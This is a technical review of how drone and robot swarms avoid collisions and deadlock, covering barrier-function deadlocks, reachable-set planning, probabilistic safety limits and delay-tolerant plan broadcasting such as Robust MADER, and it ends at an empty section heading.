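Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that two robots always deadlock if they and their goals start on one straight line and each has to get past the other. The robots set their velocities directly, and each heads for its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. At first the robots are too far apart for either limit to matter. Then one robot's limit takes effect, and later the other's. Once both limits are in effect, both robots slow down and the distance between them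 approaches the safety distance. Neither filter ever produces a sideways velocity, so the robots stay on the line and block each other.

Making one robot more aggressive doesn't prevent deadlock, because it only changes when each robot starts to slow down. Grover and colleagues also prove that three identical robots deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side. They describe deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull of a robot's goal cancels the push from its neighbours when they are exactly at the safety distance.

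It is less clear how often two drones would deadlock in flight. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) analyses the acceleration-based barrier function and proves that the deadlock states of two robots have measure zero, so a randomly chosen state has zero probability of being one. In the paper's experiments, wheeled robots deadlocked only when perfectly aligned at the start, which was so hard to arrange that the researchers placed the robots in the deadlock position to test their remedy. Wind and sensor noise would also tend to push two drones out of alignment, although drones that are almost aligned may still take a long time to get past each other.

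Larger groups of robots can get stuck in more ways. Grover and colleagues classified deadlocks by which pairs of robots are exactly at the safety distance, then counted the possible arrangements. They found one for two robots, four for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound for ten robots is almost two million. Designing a separate remedy for every arrangement is therefore impractical, although these counts don't give the probability of a deadlock.

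### Breaking the tie

When Wang and colleagues' robots detect a deadlock, they change their commands slightly, following a shared rule modelled on traffic rules. For example, two drones that face each other would separate if each moved to its own right.

The effect of such a nudge may not last, and Grover and colleagues warn that it can also break the safety limit. Their own method has three phases. First, the ordinary filter runs until a robot has almost stopped far from its goal and its command is close to zero. Then the robots circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places. Finally, they head for their goals, which now lie in opposite directions. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots reach their goals this way if the goals are farther apart than the safety distance and the controllers don't overshoot. They extend the method to three robots but leave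 four or more to future work. The manoeuvre needs free space around the robots, which a dense swarm may not have.

Other methods act before the robots stop. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator to decide when agents need help. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), each robot measures the angle between a neighbour's relative position and relative velocity. An angle near zero means the encounter is almost symmetrical, so the robot changes its speed slightly so that one of the two goes first. This helps when two paths cross, but two drones flying exactly head-on must also move sideways.

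Designers can also build the asymmetry into the quadratic program. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) do this in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, for ground robots whose corridors meet at a crossing. They add a term to the program's objective that makes some robots yield more readily than others. They prove that the robots can't all stay stopped before the crossing if one robot has priority over all the rest and every robot's own controller commands it to move from a standstill. They also warn that emergency braking of the kind Wang and colleagues use may cause deadlocks.

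In simulations of two robots, reversing the preference reversed the order in which the robots crossed. But when the robot with priority broke down 10 m before the crossing, the other went first, so the preference does not fix the order. A central computer collected both robots' states and chose both accelerations, so neither robot had to guess what the other would do. In a decentralised swarm, the drones would have to agree on the priorities before take-off.

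## What if a neighbour breaks the rule or is measured wrongly?

An agreement made before take-off only works between drones that are programmed with it and able to follow it. Another operator's drone may run different software, and a faulty drone may keep following its last command. In six of Conroy and colleagues' flights, one quadrotor failed to react and the other avoided it alone. But methods that rely on the neighbour braking leave less room for such failures. The barrier function that Wang and colleagues use lets two drones close at 12 m/s when they are 12 m outside the safety distance, because it assumes each will brake at 3 m/s². If only one brakes, they are still closing at 8.5 m/s when they reach the safety distance.

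Wrong measurements can cause a collision even if every drone follows the rule. Suppose two drones each keep to their own side of a boundary halfway between them, but each overestimates the distance to the other by 0.4 m. Each then places the boundary 0.2 m too far away, so the drones can overlap by 0.4 m.

### When braking gains nothing

A neighbour may also accelerate towards a drone. It need not be hostile, since it might be dodging a third aircraft that the first drone can't detect. Suppose drones A and B meet head-on at a closing speed *c*. A brakes at α_A while B accelerates towards it at α_B. The closing speed falls at a rate of only α_A − α_B, so the distance A needs is

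*c*² / (2(α_A − α_B))

The table gives this distance for a closing speed of 6 m/s when A brakes at 3 m/s².

| What B does | Distance A needs |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 3 m |
| Keeps its velocity | 6 m |
| Accelerates towards A at 1 m/s² | 9 m |
| Accelerates towards A at 2 m/s² | 18 m |
| Accelerates towards A at 3 m/s² | No distance is enough |

In the last row, the closing speed stays at 6 m/s however hard A brakes. Turning aside doesn't help either, because B can copy A's sideways acceleration and keep their relative velocity the same. A real neighbour could not copy A's movements without delay, but a guarantee against every possible move has to cover that case.

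A known speed limit changes the result. Suppose both drones start at 3 m/s and neither can exceed 5 m/s. B reaches its top speed after 0.67 s, and by then the gap has shrunk by 4 m. A keeps braking and then flies backwards, and the gap shrinks by another 6 m before both drones are moving at 5 m/s in the same direction. A gap of 10 m is therefore enough if A has open space behind it. If B's top speed were 6 m/s and A's were still 5 m/s, B would keep closing the gap by 1 m every second.

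Greater agility also helps. If A could brake at 4 m/s² against B's 3 m/s², it would need a gap of 18 m. Without that advantage, A can only keep its distance to allow more time. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, a gap of 60 m gives A ten seconds in which B may turn away or an operator may intervene.

### Planning for every position the neighbour could reach

A drone can prepare for all of a neighbour's possible moves by planning around the neighbour's reachable set, which is all the states the neighbour could be in over a given time, under stated assumptions about its motion. If A knows only B's top speed *V*, B may be anywhere within *Vt* of its current position after *t* seconds. If A also knows B's velocity and maximum acceleration *a*, it can instead plan for B to be anywhere within ½*at*² of where B would be at constant velocity. For a drone limited to 3 m/s and 3 m/s², the acceleration-based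 region is smaller for the first two seconds, and the speed-based region is smaller after that.

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) uses the speed limit. It is an MIT planner for a single drone flying without a map among fixed and moving obstacles. It typically divides the drone's trajectory into five pieces of equal duration and enlarges each moving obstacle more for each later piece. If an obstacle can move at up to 1 m/s and each piece lasts 0.5 s, SANDO adds 0.5 m on every side for the first piece and 2.5 m for the fifth. A planner that ignored timing would have to add 2.5 m for every piece.

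SANDO also adds the drone's own size and a margin for errors in the obstacle's measured position. It then divides the remaining free space into convex regions and looks for a smooth trajectory whose pieces each stay inside one region. Because the whole curve has to stay inside these regions, the guarantee also covers the time between steps, unlike the proof for CMC. On the real drone, planning typically took 18 to 36 ms.

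The proof allows an obstacle to reverse direction instantly, so it covers a neighbour that follows no rule, but not one that exceeds the assumed top speed. A limit taken from normal flight may be too low for a faulty drone. For example, a quadrotor whose motors stop can fall almost 5 m in the first second and reach nearly 10 m/s.

The position error must also stay within its margin, and the estimated size must be at least the true size. The drone can underestimate the size of a long object seen from one end, because the sensors may not detect how far back it extends. The proof also assumes that the drone follows its plan exactly. In practice, the margin for position error, which was 0.3 m on the real drone, can cover small tracking errors as well.

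Finally, SANDO assumes that any moving obstacle it isn't yet tracking is in space that the sensors haven't observed. It prepares for such obstacles by also enlarging the edges of the unobserved space. This assumption can fail when the sensors have mapped an object but the software hasn't yet recognised it as moving. In one real flight, SANDO began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 s before the closest approach. Over the next 2.5 s, 78% of its attempts to find a new trajectory failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight.

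### How growing sets close every route

Suppose A wants to fly between two other drones whose centres are 6 m apart. All three have a radius of 0.5 m, and the other two can fly at up to 1 m/s. After *t* seconds, A's centre must be at least 1 + *t* metres from where each of them started, so the gap closes after 2 s. If A needs 2.5 s to get there, it has no permitted route through, even though the other two would block the gap only if both turned towards it at once. If the other two could fly at up to 10 m/s, the gap would close after 0.2 s.

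Planning further ahead can therefore make a drone less likely to reach its goal safely. Kondo and colleagues tested SANDO with different planning distances in a simulated forest with 200 obstacles, about 130 of them moving. The drone reached its goal without a collision in 40% of runs when it planned 2 or 3 m ahead, 20% at 4 m and 10% at 5 or 6 m. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The longer plans also took more time to compute.

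A drone can be inside a neighbour's reachable set when it replans, because the set has moved since the last plan. If the route search treated the whole set as a solid obstacle, it would find no route out. SANDO's route search therefore only penalises routes near moving obstacles, and SANDO applies the strict limits later, when it computes the trajectory. If it finds no trajectory, the drone continues along the previous one, which is still safe, and hovers at the end.

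Hovering there is guaranteed to be safe only for the period the last plan covered. After that, an obstacle may fly into the drone. Unlike a drone's neighbours under CMC, SANDO's obstacles don't have to leave that space free, so SANDO lacks recursive feasibility.

Kondo and colleagues consider two ways to get it. Some planners plan up to the same end time at every step, so the old plan remains valid, but this doesn't suit a long mission with no fixed duration. Another way is to have the drone fly away from the obstacles, which takes open space and enough speed, as in the head-on example. The proof for this method requires the drone to be faster than every obstacle.

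### SANDO's results with and without exact positions

When the simulator gave SANDO the obstacles' exact positions, the drone reached its goal without a collision in all 30 runs, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the three planners it was compared with succeeded in 80%, 50% and at most 40% of runs, although they also received information about the obstacles' velocities or future paths. With only 30 runs, SANDO's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

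The drone did much worse when it had to find the obstacles with a simulated depth camera. With the best settings, it succeeded in 80% of runs at the easiest level, 60% at the middle one and 40% at the hardest. Late detection was the main cause of collisions. The camera covered only the area in front of the drone, and the margin for position error was zero in these runs, so the proof's assumptions did not hold.

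The real drone did all its sensing and planning on board and completed 12 flights among moving obstacles without a collision. SANDO planned for obstacle speeds of up to 0.6 m/s, and the wheeled platform in the tests moved at about 0.5 m/s. A drone flying at 10 m/s would have a reachable set 20 times as wide as the platform's after the same time.

### Errors with a known limit

Drones that follow a shared rule can allow for measurement errors without planning for everything a neighbour might do. Schmidt and Rodrigues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance for Non-Cooperative Multi-Swarm Coverage Control with Bounded Disturbance Measurements*, extend ORCA to drones that measure the wind imperfectly. Each drone subtracts its wind estimate from the velocity it wants to fly, so any error in the estimate becomes an error in its actual velocity. Because of these errors, two drones' actual relative velocity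 could be anywhere in a region around the intended one. The method moves this whole region out of the velocity obstacle, whereas ORCA moves only the intended relative velocity.

In the earlier ORCA example, the two drones had to change their relative velocity by 0.32 m/s, or 0.16 m/s each. If each wind estimate could be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s in any direction, the required change would rise to 0.52 m/s, or 0.26 m/s each.

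Schmidt and Rodrigues call their swarms non-cooperating because each one tries to cover the same region independently, as drones from different companies might. But every drone follows ORCA and makes half of the correction. The calculation also starts from both drones' preferred velocities, and a drone can't observe the preferred velocity of a drone from another swarm. The guarantee therefore holds when drones have different goals and measure the wind imperfectly, but not when a drone ignores the rule.

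### A permitted probability of collision

Preparing for the largest possible error can be wasteful if such errors are rare. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) presents a method that lets the designer choose the minimum probability that each pair of robots stays safe at each step. A robot knows positions only approximately, so it can't be sure that a command satisfies the barrier condition. The method requires the condition to hold with at least the chosen probability, and converts this requirement into a linear limit that an ordinary safety filter can use.

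In one of their simulations, 11 drones formed a series of letters with position errors of up to 0.2 m in each direction and a required probability of 90%. None collided. If each drone's error along the line between two drones is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 m, the drones can be up to 0.4 m closer than measured. But they are more than 0.22 m closer only 10% of the time, so a margin of 0.22 m is enough to meet the 90% requirement.

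But the risk adds up over a flight. If the errors at different steps are independent, a 90% guarantee at each step gives only a 35% guarantee over ten steps. The drones may do much better, since they are rarely at the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A one-minute flight with a cycle of 0.2 s has 300 steps, so a 99% guarantee for the whole flight requires about 99.997% at each step. The margin in the example then rises to 0.397 m, almost the same as in the worst case. Luo and colleagues think such a target may be too cautious for long flights, so they set the probability for each step.

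The method needs a known maximum error. Errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum, so a designer can cut off the curve's tails at the chosen probability. Setting the required probability to 100% turns the method into worst-case planning for measurement and motion errors.

Luo and colleagues also simulated two robots that ignored the others. The other five made the whole correction needed to avoid them, and one of the five took a long detour. This worked because the robots could tell which neighbours would not cooperate. A robot that mistook an uncooperative neighbour for a cooperative one would make only half the correction. The calculation also assumes that an uncooperative robot keeps its measured velocity, within a limited error, until the next measurement. If a robot has no permitted command, it slows to a stop, but a neighbour that keeps coming may still hit it.

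### When other drones have to compensate

Several drones may share a safety limit with an aircraft that none of them controls, and some of them may be unable to detect it. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, published in March 2026, has the controllable agents compensate for whatever the uncontrollable one does. At least one controllable agent has to observe the uncontrollable one, and the controllable agents exchange estimates so that each can work out roughly where all the others are. Each then evaluates the shared barrier function using its own estimates and adjusts the result so that its limit is strict enough to protect the actual shared limit.

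The proof requires that a network link all the controllable agents, directly or through others, and that the agents start inside the safe region. Every agent also has to know the barrier function and its current value. For two drones, this value depends only on the distance between them, which they could measure by radio. The uncontrollable agent's control must have a limited effect, but the other agents don't need to know the limit.

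The evidence so far comes from a simulation, and the standard quadratic program that the method adapts sets no maximum acceleration. Real drones would still need to be agile enough to compensate. If the uncontrollable aircraft can accelerate towards a drone as hard as the drone can brake, better estimates won't let the drone brake any harder.

### Penalising the worst outcomes

A limit on the probability of a collision does not account for how bad a violation would be. If a drone has two possible moves, each with a 1% chance of bringing it too close to a neighbour, the limit allows both or rules out both, even if one would take it 2 cm inside the required distance and the other 1 m inside.

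Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If the loss is the depth of the violation, the first move has a CVaR of 0.2 cm, since one in ten of its worst 10% of outcomes has a 2 cm violation and the rest have none. The second has a CVaR of 10 cm, so the drone chooses the first.

*Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR in a planner that generates thousands of random variations on a drone's current plan, scores each one, and averages them, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. To score the collision risk, the planner samples possible positions for each neighbour or obstacle and averages the worst results. The paper compares this planner with a version based on collision probability and a simpler planner that uses only current distances. The table shows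 the results over 50 simulated trials with 20 moving obstacles.

| Method | Drones that avoided collision | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 99.6% | 213 J |
| Collision probability | 98.1% | 168 J |
| Current distance only | 96.4% | 120 J |

The simpler planner also didn't predict where the obstacles would go, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of handling risk. In a second set of simulations, a more cautious setting that averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 30% raised survival only from 97.4% to 97.6%, but used 24% more energy.

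Zhang and colleagues describe their method as giving formal probabilistic guarantees, but their planner penalises risky plans without forbidding them. A drone can still choose a risky plan if the alternatives score worse overall. The risk estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of the neighbour's position, so a manoeuvre to which that distribution assigns almost no probability has almost no effect on the choice of plan.

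### Two groups that exchanged no messages

In an experiment published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues flew two groups of six Crazyflies (27 g quadrotors) through each other. The groups started in opposite corners of a 5 × 5 m area and swapped sides. The groups could not communicate with each other, and each treated the other's drones as moving obstacles with uncertain paths.

None of the 12 drones collided. The required distance was 0.4 m, and the smallest distance between any two was 0.498 m, at the start. While the groups passed through each other, the closest pair stayed about 0.5 to 0.7 m apart. Both groups spread out to make room, then drew together again.

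In the experiment, two groups crossed without exchanging plans, but both ran the same avoidance method, so each made room for the other. A motion capture system tracked the drones 120 times a second, so position errors were much smaller than they would be with onboard sensors. Zhang and colleagues report only one crossing. A test of rule-breaking would need one group to fly straight through, or to turn towards the other without warning.

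Their outdoor flight came closer to that. Four larger quadrotors flew in a triangle through a 5 m gate while other quadrotors flew back and forth on both sides of it. The four shared their plans with each other but received only the position and velocity of the other aircraft. They had no collisions, but their onboard computers could try only 2,000 variations of each plan, compared with 10,000 in simulation, and the drones responded more slowly to rapid obstacle movements.

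## Does broadcasting plans solve the problem?

In Zhang and colleagues' outdoor flight, the four drones in the triangle broadcast their plans, so they had better information about one another than about the other aircraft. A drone that receives a neighbour's planned path doesn't have to guess the neighbour's next move, prepare for every move it could make, or rely on a rule. The path usually covers several seconds, so the drone can also adjust early.

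But the neighbour's move stays pending until the message arrives, and in the meantime the drone may choose a new path of its own.

### How two drones can commit to crossing paths

Suppose drones A and B each take 100 ms to compute a new path, then commit to it and broadcast it. A message takes 80 ms to arrive, and B starts computing 30 ms after A. In the timeline, = means computing, C means the drone commits and broadcasts, and R means it receives the other drone's new path.

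```
Time (ms)  0    50   100  150  200
Drone A    ==========C----------R
Drone B       ==========C----R
```

B commits to a new path at 130 ms but doesn't receive A's new path until 180 ms. A receives B's new path at 210 ms. Each drone made sure its new path was clear of the other's old one, but the two new paths may cross. Ordinary velocity obstacles have the same flaw.

If drones A and B commit to new paths less than one message delay apart, neither can take the other's new path into account. For example, if both commit every 200 ms, out of step with each other, and messages take 50 ms, about half of A's commitments fall within 50 ms of one of B's. Such commitments cause a collision only if the new paths also conflict.

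### MADER and its two checks

*MADER* (2022) describes a planner from MIT in which each drone treats the others' committed paths as moving obstacles. The planner encloses each piece of a curved path in a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, so that the drones stay apart along the whole curve and not only at sampled moments. Smaller polyhedra leave more free space to fly through, and MADER's have less than half the volume of those from one standard method and about 1/255 of the volume of those from another.

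Once a drone has computed a path, it checks the path against any others that arrived during the computation. It then checks whether another path arrived during the first check and, if so, starts over. This is enough if messages arrive instantly, because the drone that commits second has always received the first drone's path. If messages are delayed, a path can arrive after the second check, when the drone has already committed.

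MADER's developers learned how much communication delays matter when they built real drones. Kota Kondo, who led the later work, said in MIT AeroAstro's *New algorithm keeps drones from colliding in midair* that MADER had worked very well in simulation, but that in flight "there are always communication delays".

### Robust MADER waits before it commits

In Robust MADER, Kondo and colleagues separate announcing a path from committing to it. Each drone repeats five steps.

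1. It follows its committed path, which it has already checked. Meanwhile it computes a candidate path that avoids all the paths it has stored for the other drones.
2. It checks the candidate against paths that arrived during the computation. If it finds a conflict, it starts again.
3. It broadcasts the candidate but keeps flying the committed path.
4. It waits for a fixed period, called the Delay Check, and keeps checking the candidate against new messages.
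5. If it finds a conflict, it discards the candidate and stays on the committed path. Otherwise it commits to the candidate. Either way, it broadcasts the path it is now committed to.

While A waits, B can't tell whether A will fly its old path or its candidate, so B has to avoid both. When A's next committed path arrives, B deletes everything else it has stored for A.

The next timeline repeats the example with a 100 ms wait. P means a drone publishes its candidate, + means it is waiting, and X means it discards the candidate.

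```
Time (ms)  0    50   100  150  200
Drone A    ==========P+++++++++C
Drone B       ==========P++++X
```

B receives A's candidate path at 180 ms, while B is still waiting. B finds the conflict and stays on its old path. A commits at 200 ms, which is safe because A has already checked its candidate against B's old path.

### Why the wait must cover the longest delay

If the drones waited only 40 ms, A would commit at 140 ms and B at 170 ms. A's candidate path would still reach B at 180 ms, after both drones had started flying the conflicting paths.

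Let *W* be the wait and *D* the longest possible delay. Suppose A publishes first, at time *s*, and B publishes later, at time *s*′. A's candidate reaches B by *s* + *D* at the latest, and B commits at *s*′ + *W*. Since *s*′ is later than *s*, B always receives A's candidate before committing if

*W* ≥ *D*

Two drones are safe as long as at least one of them takes the other's path into account, so it doesn't matter if B's candidate path reaches A too late. To prove this for every order of events, Kondo and colleagues list 12 combinations of when A publishes and when B receives the message. If the wait is long enough, two of these combinations can't happen. B detects the conflict in nine of the others, and A detects it in the remaining one.

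Sometimes both drones detect the conflict. In the example, if A and B published their candidates within 20 ms of each other, each would receive the other's in time and both would discard their own. This is safe, but neither drone gets its new path. A long wait also keeps a drone on an outdated path. At 10 m/s, a drone flies almost 4 m during a wait of 375 ms, the longest that Kondo and colleagues used in simulation.

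### Simulated delays of up to 300 ms

Kondo and colleagues simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle with a radius of 10 m. They ran 100 simulations at each of five added delays and set Robust MADER's wait 75 ms longer than the added delay. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision.

| Planner | 0 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MADER | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
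| MADER | 95 | 92 | 87 | 72 | 70 |
| EGO-Swarm | 34 | 27 | 27 | 48 | 29 |
| EDG-Team | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

MADER was the next best asynchronous planner, averaging 83% over the five delays. It had collisions even with no added delay, because the computer running the simulations took time to pass messages on. EDG-Team did almost as well as Robust MADER, but its drones plan jointly in crowded areas and so give up some of their independence.

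*EGO-Swarm* (2020) describes a planner in which each drone broadcasts its path at a fixed rate and its neighbours check for conflicts as soon as they receive it. Kondo and colleagues describe it as the first fully decentralised, asynchronous planner to fly on real drones. They attribute its collisions in their tests to delay, but it performed best with 200 ms of added delay and only slightly worse with 300 ms than with none. Another likely cause of the collisions is that its optimiser penalises paths that come too close to other drones but does not rule them out.

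Robust MADER had no collisions in 500 runs, which puts its collision rate in this scenario below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But the drones always waited long enough for messages to arrive, so the runs tested whether the software matched the proof, not what happens when a message arrives later than expected.

Robust MADER's safety precautions also slow the drones down. In a second set of simulations, ten drones flew among ten moving obstacles with a delay of 50 ms. Robust MADER avoided collisions in all 100 runs and MADER in 99, but the average trip took 15.8 s with Robust MADER and 10.5 s with MADER. Two of the 500 runs in the first set ended in deadlock.

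Kondo and colleagues also tried leaving out step 2. The proof still holds without it, because the Delay Check would find the same conflicts later. But the drones then published more candidates that they had to discard, so they stopped more often and took longer to arrive.

### Flights with a wait that was often too short

The real flights took place indoors. Each drone planned its own path on board, and a motion capture system helped it estimate its position. In the first ten flights, six drones flew for a minute and sent their messages through a central Wi-Fi router. The five flights with MADER produced seven potential collisions, and the five with Robust MADER produced none. But with Robust MADER, the drones spent 9.7 s per flight standing still, compared with 2.5 s with MADER, and covered about 15% less distance.

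The other 12 flights used Robust MADER, and the drones sent messages directly to one another over a mesh network. Seven of these flights had one or two moving obstacles. The top speed was 5.8 m/s with four drones and 5.6 m/s with six. None of the drones collided, but one flight ended in a deadlock.

Messages on the mesh network took 49.8 ms on average, but the slowest took 483 ms. The drones waited only 50 ms, so the condition in the proof failed about 25% of the time. These flights show that Robust MADER can work without its guarantee. Earlier work by Kondo and colleagues had found that a wait that covers 75% of delays prevents many collisions. To restore the guarantee, the drones would have had to wait 483 ms, during which a drone moving at 5.8 m/s flies 2.8 m.

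In three of the flights with six drones, a hardware fault stopped one drone from publishing its path. That drone still received the others' paths and planned around them, and no drones collided. A swarm can manage with one such drone because only one drone in each pair has to know the other's path, but two drones that both failed to publish would have no protection from each other.

### When a message never arrives

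Robust MADER waits for delayed messages, which doesn't help when a message is lost. Kondo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to AsyncBVC, which guarantees safety even if messages are lost or arrive arbitrarily late.

AsyncBVC needs messages only to relax its limits, so losing one makes a drone more cautious. As *DREAM* (Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, 2023) explains, two drones can sense each other's positions and shapes at every moment and use the same fixed procedure to compute a separating plane, so they get the same plane without exchanging messages. Each drone's plan has to stay on its own side of many such planes, including old ones. When a drone finishes planning, it broadcasts its identity and the time it started. A neighbour that receives this can drop all the planes between the two of them from before that time.

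Suppose A started planning at 1 s and again at 2 s, and B starts at 2.5 s. If B has received A's second message, it must respect the planes from 2 s to 2.5 s. If it has received only the first, it must respect all the planes from 1 s onwards. Both sets include the plane from 2 s, which A's current plan also respects, so the two plans are on opposite sides of that plane whether or not A's second message arrived.

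The planes tilt as the drones move, so each old plane a drone must respect can cut off more of the space ahead of it. If messages keep failing to arrive, the drone may have hardly any room left. The method also works only if every drone follows it and can sense its teammates. Kondo and colleagues add that AsyncBVC checks its paths only at separate points, so it doesn't guarantee safety between those points.

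DREAM extends this method to handle moving obstacles. It looks for the path that crosses the fewest planes, so it can cross some if it finds no better route. In *MC-Swarm*, Lee and Park (2025) tested DREAM in an empty 3 × 3 × 1 m space. It succeeded in all 30 runs with 10 drones, 93% of runs with 15 and 70% with 20. Lee and Park attribute the failures to deadlock.

### Broadcasting reachable sets outdoors

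Phillips and colleagues tested broadcasting with cheap radios, GPS errors and wind. Every 0.5 s, each drone computed a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next 4 s, and broadcast that box instead of a path. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

Up to eight drones followed targets on the ground over an area of 7,800 m². The ground station then sent every drone to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty swarm controller might. In all 140 vehicle flights recorded this way, the drones detected the forced collision, on average 3.2 s before it would have happened, and avoided it.

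If the 140 attempts were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 2%. But drones in the same flight shared wind, radio conditions and command, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The slowest messages left little time to brake. Each drone's longest broadcast time was between 0.58 and 0.97 s in the first phase of flights and between 1.9 and 2.8 s in the second. A box that takes 2.8 s to arrive covers only the next 1.2 s, in which a drone at its top speed of 10 m/s flies 12 m. To stop within that distance, it would have to brake at 4.2 m/s² or more. A drone that can brake at only 3 m/s² needs 16.7 m, so it would stop in time only if the error margins in the boxes had triggered the alarm earlier. With a typical delay of 0.5 s, it has 35 m.

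Only about 60% of messages arrive, so the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Phillips and colleagues therefore calculate that a drone should have a 99% chance of receiving at least one of five, and they choose the time between broadcasts so that five fit into the time available. However, their formula adds the broadcast delay to the 4 s horizon, although a delay reduces the time available. If the delay is 0.5 s, 3.5 s remain, and eight messages still fit. If it is 2.8 s, only three fit, and the probability falls to 94%. Some of these messages would also arrive too late for the drone to stop.

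The calculation treats each loss as independent, but radio losses often come in bursts, for example when a building blocks the signal or somebody jams it. A drone that loses its link for 4 s misses eight messages in a row, even if the calculation gives this a low probability.

### How far the boxes support a guarantee

Phillips and colleagues compute the boxes by assuming that the drone keeps its current velocity, with margins of 1.5 m for position and 1.5 m/s for velocity. The boxes therefore leave out many of the moves a neighbour might be about to make, although they describe their approach as providing "formal set-based safety guarantees".

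If a drone is hovering when it computes its box, the box extends at most 7.5 m in each direction, even if the full velocity margin applies for all 4 s. If the drone then accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², it leaves the box after 2.2 s. Its neighbours would normally receive its next box in time, but if that box takes 2.8 s to arrive, or never arrives, they are still relying on the old one.

A true worst-case box would be too large to use. A drone that can accelerate at 3 m/s² up to 10 m/s can travel 23 m from a hover in 4 s, so two hovering drones less than about 46 m apart would set off the alarm. Eight drones in a 7,800 m² square (88 m on each side) could hardly avoid coming that close.

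The boxes cover a neighbour that brakes in a straight line, because each box contains the whole stretch from the drone's current position to where it would be after 4 s. If two drones' boxes don't overlap, the drones can't collide during those 4 s as long as each flies straight on or brakes and the errors stay within the margins. This guarantee is useful but much narrower than one that covers every possible move. The flights mostly tested this easier case, since the drones were all heading for one fixed point, and sudden turns would have been a harder test.

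The boxes can also cause false alarms. A single box covers the full 4 s, so two drones that would pass through the same place three seconds apart still have overlapping boxes and brake. Because of the velocity margin, drones in formation may also have to stay as much as 15 m apart, even when hovering.

Phillips and colleagues found these limits only because they flew outdoors, which few researchers do. They surveyed 330 papers on robot swarms and multi-robot systems from the last five years of four major conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1%, or about three papers, tested more than three drones outdoors. Most methods for avoiding collisions in a swarm have therefore never been tested with a radio that loses 40% of its messages.

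### Planners that need fewer messages

A drone can also send its plans to fewer others. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) limits how far a vehicle may plan based on its radio range. Each plan has to stay within a radius *R* of where the vehicle made it, and ends in a manoeuvre the vehicle can continue forever, such as flying in a circle.

Suppose each path stays within *R* of where the vehicle planned it, and B makes a new plan while A is following an older one. A's current position and the rest of its path are both within *R* of where A planned, so they may be up to 2*R* apart. B's new path stays within *R* of B's current position. The two paths could therefore bring the vehicles closer than the safety distance δ only if A and B are less than 3*R* + δ apart when B plans. A radio with that range reaches every vehicle whose path could conflict with B's. With a radio range of 100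 m and a safety distance of 2 m, each vehicle may plan up to 32.7 m from its current position.

Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles that moved like fixed-wing aircraft through a city-like map. None came too close to another. All reached their goals except in the runs with 128 vehicles, where 97% did and a deadlock kept the rest from arriving. With 32 vehicles, each had fewer than five neighbours on average when it replanned, so the number of plans a vehicle has to check depends on how crowded its surroundings are rather than on the size of the swarm.

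However, the proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that two vehicles within radio range never change their plans at the same moment. This rules out the situation in the first timeline. Vielmetti and colleagues acknowledge that real networks will need further work and suggest a scheme like Robust MADER's.

Lee and Park go further and have drones exchange only their starting points and goals, before the flight. Every 0.02 s, each drone calculates intermediate targets for the entire swarm, along with regions that keep the drones apart. All the drones run the same calculation on the same positions, so they get the same results without sending them to each other. Each drone's new path must stay inside its regions from all the recent updates. As with AsyncBVC's planes, this means any two drones' current paths stay within regions from at least one common update, even though the drones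 plan at different times. Lee and Park prove that the drones avoid collision and deadlock.

The proof requires synchronised clocks, a known map and a way for every drone to detect all the others without delay. If one drone measured a position differently, it might calculate different targets from the rest. Lee and Park handle errors by doubling each drone's radius in the software from 7.5 to 15 cm, but this margin doesn't ensure that the drones agree on their targets.

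In a test of the method, eight Crazyflies had to get through 0.5 m gaps in an indoor maze. A motion capture system supplied their positions, and each drone had its own control computer on the ground. All eight reached their goals without a collision in 38.2 s. In a second version, the drones also shared which of them had reached their intermediate targets, so those drones could move on without waiting for the rest. This cut the time to 24.9 s. A small amount of communication can therefore save time even when safety doesn't depend on it.

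Other planners still exchange plans but can work with fewer or later messages. *Communication-Aware Asynchronous Distributed Trajectory Optimization for UAV Swarm* (2025) simulated six drones that planned their paths together by repeatedly exchanging partial results. When each link worked only half the time, the drones found almost the same paths as with perfect communication but took longer to compute them. *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) uses a similar exchange, but each robot adjusts the weight it gives a neighbour's data according to how delayed that data tends to be. This raised success rates under several patterns of delay. With such methods, a drone still can't respond to a neighbour's change of plan until it receives a message about it.

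The delay a swarm can tolerate also depends on how the drones approach each other. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) simulated 150 drones with delays of 1 to 5 s, far longer than in Robust MADER's tests. In two of the three scenarios, the success rate fell only from about 96% to just above 92% as the delay grew, because conflicts developed slowly. The success rate dropped noticeably in the third scenario, where the drones flew directly at each other across two circles and had less time to react.

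## Can learned policies cope with moves they cannot see?

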